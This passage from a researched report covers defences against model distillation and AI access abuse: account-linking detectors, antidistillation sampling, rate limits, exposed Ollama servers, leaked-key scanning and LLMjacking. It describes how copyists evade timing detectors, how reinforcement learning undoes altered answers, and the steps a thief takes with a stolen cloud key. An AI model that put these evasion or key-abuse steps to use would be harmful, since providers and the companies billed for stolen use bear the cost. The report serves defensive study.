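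Linking accounts makes the same detector far more useful. Suppose payment and sign-up details sort the million accounts into groups of 20, and the 100 copyists fill five of them. The provider investigates a group only if the detector flags at least three of its accounts. For a group of honest users, the probability of that is about:

(20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6) × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0000011

With 50,000 honest groups, the provider can expect about 0.06 false alarms, or one in every 17 or 18 searches of this size. In a group of copyists, the detector flags 18 accounts on average, so all five groups will almost certainly qualify. The provider identifies all 100 copyists, including the ten that the detector missed, and probably no honest customers.

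Real groups are much less tidy than this calculation assumes, and false alarms on honest accounts are often not independent, as it requires. Khilar simulated honest testers working through a public set of maths problems from three or ten accounts. These testers triggered one detector in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did. Linking accounts removes random errors, but a company that tests models from ten accounts will still look like a copying ring. A provider can usually settle the question by asking the customer, provided a person reviews the case before the accounts are closed.

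Links also help to find the rest of a campaign. When the detector that reacted to the honest testers caught a simulated campaign, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged were copyists, but it flagged only 12–31% of the copyists. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, a search for others with similar shifts in topic recovered 96–100% of them. For this test, Khilar assumed the provider knew the size of the campaign and had an ideal threshold, so a real search would do worse.

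### Linking accounts by timing

The start and finish times of requests can connect accounts that share no card, address or wording. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies the program that decides which account sends each request. Suppose a copyist has 40 accounts but runs only eight copies of this program. Each copy sends a question, waits for the answer and then moves to another account. No more than eight requests are ever in progress, and when one account goes quiet, another soon becomes busy, a pattern that 40 unrelated people would not produce.

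The measure compares how much the total number of requests in progress varies with how much each account varies by itself:

R = variance of the total ÷ sum of the accounts' variances

Unrelated accounts give an R of about 1. If the eight copies are each busy 80% of the time and choose accounts at random, R is about 0.2, because one account's rise offsets another's fall.

Khilar tested whether timing could find the rest of a campaign when the provider already knew 20% of its accounts. In a live test with 742 accounts, ranking the others took 20 minutes of traffic. When programs chose accounts at random, a campaign account ranked above an unrelated one 92–95% of the time (an AUC of 0.92–0.95). The AUC was only 0.64–0.74 for a program that kept each account for a minute before switching. Even with random switching, 28% of the accounts that would have been flagged in an earlier run were innocent.

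A provider can strengthen the evidence with an experiment. For each request from the suspected accounts, it decides at random, with even odds, whether to deliver the end of the answer 150 milliseconds late. If the next request from a different account also tends to arrive late after a delayed answer, the same program probably controls both accounts. The provider can calculate the chance of a coincidence exactly because it randomised the delays itself. But in Khilar's tests, random waits of up to two seconds between requests hid the effect over 36 minutes.

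Copyists can avoid all of these tests by running one program for each account and never switching, which makes them look like separate honest customers running long jobs. An honest company that spread its work over ten accounts was the easiest group to link, with an AUC of 1.00. Shared timing is evidence that accounts use the same software, but the provider needs the prompts or payment records to find out why.

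### The campaigns that providers have disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The same year, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that people linked to Alibaba had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory against six Chinese companies. Anthropic followed two days later with its September report, which covers seven. Its figures for the two reports are:

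| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not included | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | Not included | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not included | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
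| SenseTime | Not included | No figure |

The increase may reflect better detection as well as more copying. The account numbers are also hard to compare. ThreatCluster gives about 25,000 for the Alibaba campaign in June, while the September report mentions a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The periods differ, and Anthropic may have changed how it counts.

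Not every exchange produced an answer used for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work. The totals measure activity by people Anthropic attributes to each company, but not how much any rival model improved.

Several companies obtained answers in ways that a provider would struggle to recognise from prompts alone. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so the people who sent the requests may not have known that anyone would train on the answers. MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company, apparently to collect what its customers asked and received.

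### How firm the attributions are

Finding a group of linked accounts is easier than proving which company is behind it. In February, Anthropic said it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, the machines involved and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same people. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing with the company's published product plans. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic's report only describes it.

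The September report describes what the companies did in much more detail than how Anthropic identified them. For a case about fake dating apps, it lists web domains and an IP address that others can check, but it lists none for the distillation campaigns.

Shared resellers make attribution especially uncertain. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a link between two accounts may show only that the same reseller opened both. Anthropic recognises this problem and tries to identify the organisation behind the requests instead of banning accounts one at a time. OpenAI's separate claim that people working for Moonshot were involved in the July reasoning campaign adds some support, although OpenAI didn't publish its evidence either.

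The advisory has the backing of three government agencies, but its main text presents conclusions without the supporting logs, and one of its lists contains a serious error. It names 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after that period. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, so neither model can have contributed to the original version. The agencies may have meant later versions or combined several campaigns. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, presents the advisory's claims as allegations.

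The public replies have been brief. When a White House memo made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a more cautious observer, Qian, who says such beliefs are shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

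Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. In its February report, it uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back its competitors. But copyists are paying customers, and 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of their traffic. The company therefore probably didn't invent the traffic, though the lost revenue doesn't show who sent it.

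Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some evidence, since if it published the exact metadata that identified a researcher, others would know to remove it. It could still let independent investigators examine the logs in confidence and publish their conclusions. Until a provider does that, outsiders have good grounds to believe that large copying campaigns exist, but weaker grounds to accept the exact totals or the name given for who ran each campaign.

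## Rate limits, identity checks and altered answers

A provider that suspects a group of accounts of copying its model can limit their requests, check who is behind them, close them, or alter the answers they get. The first three measures make further answers harder to get, while altering the answers makes them less useful for training.

### How a rate limit works

Many rate limits use an algorithm called the token bucket. The tokens in its name are permits, not units of text, so "credits" is a less confusing word for them. Each customer has a bucket that holds at most B credits and refills at r credits per second. When a request arrives, the provider's software takes three steps:

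1. It adds r credits for every second since the customer's last request, stopping at B.
2. It checks whether the bucket holds enough credits to pay for the new request.
3. If so, it subtracts them and passes the request to the model. If not, it refuses the request and usually reports how long to wait.

If each request costs one credit, the most that a customer can send in T seconds is:

maximum requests = B + r × T

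Suppose the bucket holds 60 credits and refills at one credit per second. After a quiet minute, the customer can send 60 requests at once and then one per second. A simpler limit of 60 requests per clock minute would let the customer send 60 at the end of one minute and 60 at the start of the next, or 120 within a couple of seconds.

One request to a language model may contain ten tokens of text and another 100,000, so a provider can keep separate buckets for requests, input text and output text. Because the provider cannot know an answer's length in advance, it can reserve credits for the longest answer the customer allows and return any that are unused.

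The provider also has to decide whose requests count towards each rate limit. A limit on a single API key restricts a faulty script or someone using a stolen key, but customers can usually get around it by creating more keys. A limit on the account, or on the organisation that pays for it, covers all of those keys together. A limit on an IP address applies to every account that uses the address, so it can slow down a whole university.

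Limits like these mainly share out computing power and cap bills, and they are far too loose to stop copying. The bucket in the example allows 86,460 requests a day, while the average account sent about 860 at the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

### What a limit costs a copyist

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 each. Spread over a month, that would be 22 a day. On the two busiest days of the July campaign against OpenAI, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, or four each. A rate limit low enough to stop either group would also stop many people who use a chatbot at work.

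A tighter limit does force the copyist to buy more accounts. To collect 16 million answers, a copyist who always used the full allowance would need roughly this many:

| Answers per account per day | If each account lasts 30 days | If each account lasts 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 530 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 5,300 | 32,000 |
| 20 | 27,000 | 160,000 |

The accounts add to the price of every answer:

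extra cost per answer = price of an account ÷ (daily limit × days before the account is closed)

If an account costs $5, allows 100 answers a day and lasts five days, it adds one cent to the cost of each answer, or $160,000 for the whole collection of 16 million. That alone would not deter a company that is developing a large model. But a rate limit reduces the number of answers per day, a ban shortens the account's life, and an identity check raises the account's price. Halving the limit, closing accounts in half the time and doubling the price of an account would together multiply the extra cost by eight. Cutting the limit to one-eighth would have the same effect on cost, but honest customers would notice it much more.

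### Checking who the customer is

An identity check makes each account harder to obtain. An email address costs almost nothing, and people can rent phone numbers in bulk, but a government document matched to a live photograph is harder to fake thousands of times. For a business, the provider can look up the company's registration, owners and bank account.

Some customers are ineligible whatever they ask the model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so it can close an account on those grounds without proving that anyone trained on the answers. In February, it said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

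Strict checks on one route push copyists towards another. The proxy networks Anthropic described spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The NSA, CISA and FBI say copyists' software switches routes automatically when a provider blocks one. The provider therefore depends on how carefully each cloud platform checks its customers. A check at sign-up also cannot stop a real person from selling a verified account later, or a real company from passing its answers to someone else. Repeating the check when an account's use suddenly changes would catch some of these cases.

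Every extra step also turns away some honest customers. In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) describes a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access, and says companies' efforts against misuse have had mixed success. One compromise is to ask for identity documents only above a certain volume of use. However, copyists can stay below the threshold by using more accounts. Some of the campaigns made only a few exchanges per account each day and would have stayed below it.

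### Closing whole networks

When a provider closes accounts one at a time, the copyist replaces them and can work out which behaviour led to the closures. OpenAI instead looks for links between accounts and closes the whole group. It closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week this way, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the number rose sharply over the summer. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI says it aims only to ensure that copyists get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost.

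The number of bans is a poor measure of how much copying they prevent. Suppose a network opens 1,000 accounts a day and the provider closes each one after a week, so about 7,000 are in use at any time. If the provider learns to close them after a day, only about 1,000 are in use. The network's capacity to copy falls by six-sevenths, but the provider still bans 1,000 accounts a day. A rising count may also just mean that more people are copying.

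Group bans can catch innocent people. If accounts share a reseller, its ordinary customers may lose access along with the copyist, even if they thought the reseller was legitimate. A provider can reduce the harm by restricting rather than banning loosely linked accounts until a person has reviewed them. Customers also need a way to appeal after their accounts are closed.

### Approval for intermediaries

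OpenAI's new usage policies, which took effect on November 20, 2026, require its review and approval before anyone can run a service that connects other people directly to its models. A company that only builds the models into a feature of its own app doesn't need this review or approval.

As a condition of approval, the provider could require an intermediary to check its customers, keep logs and attach a stable code to each customer's requests, so that the provider can tell customers apart. Requiring approval also simplifies enforcement, because OpenAI can cut off an unapproved reseller without showing that any of its customers trained a model. Resellers that already hide from the provider will not apply, so the rule mainly helps to distinguish them from legitimate services.

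The same policies forbid people to use OpenAI's models or their outputs to build a rival model by creating training data or tasks, grading or ranking answers, or selecting data. They apply even to people who do this work for others without training a model themselves, which matters for companies that sell transcripts, such as the vendors that Anthropic says supplied SenseTime. Some distillation is permitted, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The two may look the same in a request log because the difference depends on what the provider has agreed to.

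Providers do not appear to have published figures on how much copying any of these measures prevents. The most useful figures would be how long a banned network takes to regain its earlier volume, how much resellers charge for access, and what share of bans providers reverse on appeal. There is much more evidence on altered answers, though nearly all of it comes from experiments with small models.

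### Altering the answers

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies subtly change their responses to users they suspect of copying their models, so that the responses are less useful for training. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that this applies to requests that a provider is highly confident are malicious. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the suggested changes as shallower reasoning, different but correct lines of reasoning, and variations in style. The provider would not tell the account holder about the changes, because a copyist who knew would switch to another account.

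Changing the style of a model's answers probably does little to stop others from training a copy on them. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences by training a 7-billion-parameter student model on 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. The student scored 67.8% on a set of competition maths problems when trained on unaltered answers, and 69.4% when another model had first rewritten every answer as freely as it could without introducing errors.

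Wrong answers also did surprisingly little damage. Jiang replaced up to 30% of the answers with plausible incorrect ones, and the student's maths and programming scores hardly changed, though its score for general conversation fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Cutting long answers short had little effect on any of the scores.

Only removing the working made a large difference. The student model's maths score fell to 31.4% when it was trained on final answers alone. Its programming score did not fall, probably because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem. The student was a capable assistant before the experiment, which may explain some of its resilience. A weaker student might depend more on the answers, so altered answers might harm it more.

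### Antidistillation sampling

A more targeted approach is to choose words that read normally but push the weights of a student model trained on them in the wrong direction. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this one token at a time, using a small proxy model to stand in for the copyist's student.

Let ℓ be the proxy's loss on a set of test problems, so that a higher ℓ means a worse student. Training on a token moves the student's weights in the direction that makes that token more probable. For a small step of size η, the effect on the student is:

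change in ℓ ≈ η × ⟨∇ℓ, ∇log p(token)⟩

Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients, which measures how closely they align. If the result is positive, learning this token makes the student worse. Calculating this result directly would require a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, at every step of every answer.

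The shortcut is that the product is the same in either order. It also measures how much more probable the token becomes when someone moves the weights along ∇ℓ, which is to say when someone makes the student worse. Savani and colleagues therefore make one spoiled copy of the proxy in advance, by moving its weights a small distance ε along ∇ℓ. As the teacher writes, they compare the two versions:

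Δ(token) = (log p(token) in the spoiled copy − log p(token) in the proxy) ÷ ε

The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to:

exp(log p(token) in the teacher ÷ τ + λ × Δ(token))

Here τ is the temperature, which controls how random the teacher's output is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If λ × Δ is −0.5 for the first, 0.5 for the second and 0 for the third, the new probabilities are about 38%, 52% and 10%. The second token is now the most likely. It already had a reasonable probability under the teacher, but it has a higher one under the spoiled student.

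In the main experiment, the teacher had 7 billion weights and the proxy had 3 billion. The student also had 3 billion but came from a different family of models. The teacher scored 72% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, and ordinary distillation raised the student's score to 52%. Making the teacher write more randomly lowered its own accuracy by 4% but left the student at about 52%. Antidistillation sampling, with the same loss of accuracy for the teacher, reduced the student's score to as low as 40%.

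The 4% understates what a user would lose, because the test checks only the teacher's final answer. In one published example, the teacher's response to a question about a painter's sales began with the word "fiber" repeated and a statement that it could not help with such calculations, followed by a correct solution. The test would count this as a success. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cases of meaningless fragments and sudden changes of language before a correct answer.

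Antidistillation sampling also runs the proxy twice for every token. Zico Kolter, one of the inventors, pointed to this extra computation in *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, and said, "I don't think this is something you want to do yet." He also expected that people could get around the defence by filtering the answers.

Later methods try to reduce these drawbacks. Dao and colleagues train a small add-on to the teacher in advance, so the proxy is not needed once the model is in use. During training, one objective makes the text harder to learn from and another keeps it close to what the teacher would normally write. When the two conflict, the software gives the protective objective more weight so that the other does not cancel it. The provider can then set the add-on's strength from zero, which restores the original model exactly, to one.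 In principle, the provider could turn it on only for suspects. The researchers report that copying became much less successful, with little loss of accuracy or fluency.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of a trace, which makes the alteration harder to notice. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the trace after the teacher has finished, so the teacher's accuracy is unaffected. Its method remained effective against students with up to 32 billion weights. All of these methods protect reasoning that users can read, so they are less useful to a provider that already hides the full trace.

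### What further training undoes

These experiments mostly test the student straight after distillation, but a serious copyist would then use reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) repeated antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At first, the students trained on altered answers did worse than one trained on normal answers. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up, and they did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so even the altered answers had helped them.

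Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but it also made the teacher useless by cutting its performance by 86%. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial product.

Their explanation is that distillation gives a student model a wider range of approaches, so it is more likely to solve a hard problem at least once in many tries. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful tries more frequent. A student that has learned the right approach along with some bad habits can therefore lose the habits later, provided a computer can check its answers.

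They found much the same with summaries. A weak model reconstructed reasoning from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, a student trained on that reasoning did about as well as one trained on the full traces. A gap remained in OpenAI's experiment, but OpenAI used the summaries unchanged, applied only a little reinforcement learning and tested security skills, whereas Javaheri and colleagues tested the maths skills of students with up to 3 billion weights. Neither experiment establishes what would happen with a large model and a large training budget.

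Refusing all questions on a subject may work better than altering answers on every subject. Javaheri and colleagues point to Claude Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity questions, which reportedly stopped a rival's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills. Honest security staff also lose the model's help with these questions.

### Innocent suspects

A provider that alters answers only for customers it suspects could alter them much more heavily, because the altered answers no longer have to be good enough for all its customers. Honest customers it flagged by mistake would get these worse answers too.

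A detector with a 0.1% false positive rate flags about 1,000 honest customers among a million accounts. If each of them asks 1,000 questions, and altering the answers reduces the share that are correct from 80% to 72%, they receive 80,000 extra wrong answers in total. A provider that alters answers should therefore require evidence from linked accounts before doing so.

Customers whose accounts are closed know it and can complain, but those who get altered answers may blame the model, or may not notice until a faulty calculation has caused trouble. Altering answers also harms customers who were never flagged. SecureWorld points out that heavy users who know about the recommendation may start to wonder whether they are getting worse answers.

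The agencies recommend alterations that leave the answer correct, and only where the provider is confident, which addresses much of the safety concern. But changes of style, which are alterations of this kind, had no effect in Jiang's experiment. There is better evidence for making the reasoning shallower, at least for maths, but that is a greater loss to an honest customer who needs to follow the argument.

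The alterations may not stay secret for long either. The agencies say copyists already run quality checks to detect countermeasures. If the checks work, altering answers has much the same effect as banning the account, because the copyist abandons it. Altering answers may still do the copyist more harm than a ban, because the copyist can't be sure how many of the answers already collected are usable.

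### Privacy, storage and research

Identity checks and account linking require the provider to collect documents, payment details and patterns of use from people who have done nothing wrong. A store of passport scans is a target for thieves. Some users, such as a journalist or a patient with an embarrassing question, also have good reason not to attach their name to what they ask. A provider can reduce these problems by exempting low-volume users and by using an outside verification company and keeping only the result, though that company still holds the documents unless it deletes them.

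Customers who were promised that the provider stores nothing can object that comparing thousands of requests over several weeks requires some record of them. The provider can check each request while the model is answering it, delete the text, and keep only token counts, times and the result of the check. Those records are enough for rate limits and for linking accounts by timing, but not for searching later for repeated templates. Keeping embeddings instead of the text only partly solves the problem, because an embedding reveals a good deal about what someone wrote. The provider could also offer no-storage contracts only to customers whose identity and business it has examined closely, and accept that it will see less of what they do.

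In the logs, independent researchers often look like people trying to copy the model. If a provider secretly altered the answers it gave them, the researchers might publish a false result about the model's accuracy or safety. In response to this concern, the agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes.

But to tell them, the provider has to know who they are, and it can then treat them differently when they test its model. It can also decide who counts as a researcher. An independent body could approve researchers and give them credentials that exempt them from altered answers without revealing which study they are working on. A few unannounced tests from ordinary accounts would then show whether the public gets the same model.

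Contract terms can also restrict research. Javaheri and colleagues extracted full reasoning traces from GPT-5 mini to test how much protection its summaries provided. They reported the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which approved publication. OpenAI's November policies expressly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning, so anyone planning a similar study would be wise to get permission first.

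## Open servers, leaked keys and resold access

Rate limits and bans work on accounts that a provider can see and judge. But many exposures begin elsewhere with an ordinary mistake, such as starting a model server without a password, publishing an API key, or giving a contractor a login that other people end up using.

### Model servers without a password

Ollama is a free program for running open models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* explains that changing a single setting opens it to the internet. An owner might do this to let a colleague use the model, but everyone else on the internet can then use it too unless a firewall or password blocks them.

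Strangers can find open Ollama servers through Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected devices. Both continually contact addresses across the internet and record which programs reply. Each program listens on a numbered port, normally 11434 for Ollama, and its reply often contains its name. A search for that port and name returns a list of likely Ollama servers.

In a survey published in September 2025, Cisco, the network equipment company, looked for open servers. Its tool took addresses from Shodan and sent each server a simple sum. A correct answer meant the server accepted requests from anyone, while an "unauthorised" or "forbidden" error meant it had some access control. The tool found 1,139 open servers, more than 1,000 of them in the first ten minutes.

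Only 214 of those servers had a model ready to respond to prompts. The rest still accepted commands, so a stranger could have uploaded a model or changed the configuration. Most of the working models were versions of Mistral and Llama, which anyone can download, so their owners risked losing computing power more than confidential information. But a few were custom models, some with names that identified their owners, and outsiders could query these as often as they liked.

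In January 2026, SentinelOne and Censys reported a much larger count of 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries, recorded over 293 days. The 150-fold difference doesn't measure growth in exposure, because Cisco searched one index over a short period, while SentinelOne counted every host that appeared at any time in almost ten months. More than a third of those hosts appeared only once, and a home computer whose address changed may have counted as several. About 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the sightings, so that number is a better guide to how many servers stay open.

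Nearly half of the hosts advertised tool calling, which SentinelOne considers the most serious risk because a model with tools can run code or reach other systems. The figure probably overstates the danger, because Ollama lists tool calling as a feature of the model whether or not the owner has connected any tools. A server that looks up company documents before answering is a clearer threat, since a stranger could ask it to summarise the project plan. SentinelOne found combinations of models typical of such servers.

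Over half the hosts were on the kind of telecom networks that serve homes. A company that scans only its own addresses would miss a server on an employee's home connection, even if that server held company files.

An owner can fix the problem by setting Ollama to accept connections only from its own computer again, or by putting it behind a private network or a gateway that requires a key. Cisco also suggests changing the port and removing the program's name from its replies. Those changes would hide the server from surveys like Cisco's, but also from the owner's security team, and anyone who found it could still use it.

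### How secret scanning finds a leaked key

An API key works for whoever holds it. Developers sometimes paste one into a program for a quick test and later publish the program with the key still inside. Others put a key in the code of a web page, where any visitor can read it. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists leaked keys in developers' files as one of five ways to get access to a model that somebody else pays for.

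Secret scanning searches code for such keys. Many providers start their keys with the same few characters, so the scanner can look for that prefix followed by the right number of letters and digits. For keys without a fixed format, it can measure how random a string looks:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, while a random 40-character key made of letters and digits scores about 4.7. Images stored as text and random file names also score highly, so this test produces many more false positives than a search for a known prefix.

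A scanner can test a suspected key by using it to send the provider a harmless request. If the request succeeds, the key is live. GitHub passes keys found in public code to the companies that issued them, which can cancel the keys or warn their owners.

The best time to scan code for keys is before it leaves the developer's computer or as it reaches the code-sharing site, because thieves can run the same searches on public code. The owner has to cancel a published key, even after deleting it from the file, because the project's history keeps the earlier version and someone may already have copied the key.

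Code scanning can't find keys that malware steals from a computer. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined data from 5,871 infected machines that was released on Telegram on August 2, 2026. The data included thousands of session tokens that still worked. These strings keep a browser logged in, so a thief who copies one needs neither the password nor the second login step. If the sessions had been shorter, fewer tokens would still have worked when the data was released.

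### LLMjacking

LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run models at the victim's expense. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), written for the cloud security company Sysdig, describes an early case. The attackers broke into a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and stole its cloud credentials. Their software could test credentials for ten AI services. Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, a relay that lets a seller provide access through a pool of stolen keys without revealing the keys to buyers.

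He calculated what a thief could spend by using one Claude model at the full default quota in four cloud regions. The quota was 500,000 tokens a minute, and 1,000 tokens cost $0.016 on average:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

That was a theoretical maximum for one model, but real bills have since passed it. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on November 2 with Google's incident response firm Mandiant, draws on breaches that Mandiant investigated. In individual cases, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). These are the worst cases, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss.

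The thieves often resell the access they steal. Google calls the relays that pool stolen keys "LLM Mixers", and they work much like the proxy networks that copyists use. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models while a victim company paid almost $1 million in model costs. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) names a service with an unlimited plan at that price, Jet Night, and says Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Buyers may not know where the access comes from, but an unlimited plan far below the provider's own price is a strong hint that it is stolen.

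Prices elsewhere in this market are less extreme. Techzine describes an earlier campaign that sold access at 40–60% below retail, and reports that the average price of an AI account doubled in 2026. The increase could mean that providers are closing accounts faster, or just that demand has grown.

A company that doesn't use AI can still fall victim, because a thief with a general cloud key and broad rights can switch on the provider's model services, as happened in several of Google's cases. *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用 AIモデル料金を被害者負担にする「LLMjacking」* (三村, 2026) describes a case found by the security company Fortinet, in which someone used a long-lived key with full administrator rights to run paid models on Amazon's cloud. The same rights can also give intruders access to sensitive data. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports a suspected link between LLMjacking and the breach of the AI company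 Fireworks AI, where intruders also reached customers' data and partial model weights.

### Outsiders on a restricted model

Some providers limit their most dangerous models to a few approved organisations. In April 2026, Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and had used the model regularly since then.

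They reportedly got in using the credentials of a forum member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). The company said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems.

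If the account is right, this would have been hard to spot in the request logs, because the credentials were valid and belonged to someone whose job involved the company's models. The group also reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks, so a monitor for hacking requests might not have flagged anything. Better clues would be a login from an unfamiliar device, use outside the contractor's working hours, or one person's credentials active in two cities. Tying each login to a particular device would make logins harder to share, though an insider could still let friends use an approved computer.

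### What to check, and how often

A company needs a list of every place where it runs or pays for a model, with a named owner for each. It can start with cloud bills, firewall records and a search of its code for calls to AI services. The list should also include cloud accounts where nobody uses AI, so that new model activity there raises an alarm. Google's researchers advise treating any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical security incident.

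The list will be incomplete, so the company should also run scheduled searches or scans for its own servers from outside its network, as Cisco recommends. An outside scan shows what a stranger can reach, whereas a scan from inside the office can reach a server only because the scanner is on a trusted network, or miss one on a forgotten cloud account. Each new result should go to the person responsible for that server, and a result with no owner should be treated as an incident until someone claims it.

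Keys should expire quickly and permit as little as possible. If a key lasts an hour, a thief who finds it in last month's code can't use it. If it can call only one model, a thief can't create new accounts with it. Long-running software can request a fresh key automatically, although whatever it uses to make that request then needs protection too.

Quotas limit the damage when other safeguards fail. Suppose the company in Brucato's calculation needed only 5,000 tokens a minute in one region. If it set the quota at 10,000 and blocked the other three regions, a thief could spend at most about $230 a day instead of $46,080. But the thief would also use up the company's own allowance, which might stop the company's product from working.

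A spending alert only sends a message, so it helps only if it arrives quickly and someone is available to read it. At $100,000 a day, each hour of delay costs about $4,200. Billing data can lag by hours, so an alert based on token counts will usually arrive sooner. Sugue reports one case with more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. At a small company, that rate would stand out from normal traffic within minutes.

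A decoy key looks real but gives access to nothing. The owner leaves it where a thief would search, such as a settings file or a private code project, and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. No legitimate software needs the key, so false alarms are rare, though a curious employee or the company's own secret scanner could cause one. If each place has a different decoy, the alarm also shows where the thief has been. As with a canary in training data, a detection is clear evidence of a leak, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that nothing leaked, because a thief may take only the real keys or recognise the decoy.

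### One stolen key, from first use to cancellation

Suppose a company accidentally publishes a long-lived key to its account on Amazon's cloud, where a service called Bedrock hosts models. CloudTrail logs actions in the account, and an optional model log stores prompts and answers. The times below are invented, but the thief's steps follow Brucato's case and a post by O RLY CYBER (2026) that summarises research by the monitoring company Datadog.

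| Time | Event | What the logs record |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The thief checks that the key works | CloudTrail: `GetCallerIdentity`, with the key's ID, IP address and software |
| 02:11 | The thief lists the models on offer in several regions | CloudTrail: `ListFoundationModels`, once for each region |
| 02:12 | The thief sends a tiny or deliberately invalid test request | CloudTrail: the model's name and any error, but not the prompt |
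| 02:13 | The thief checks whether the company stores prompts | CloudTrail: `GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` |
| 02:30 | A reseller's customers start using the key | CloudTrail: a flood of model calls. Model log, if switched on: prompts, answers and token counts |
| 08:30 | A spending alert arrives | Billing records: the charges, but not who caused them |
| 08:40 | The company disables the key | CloudTrail: the change and who made it |

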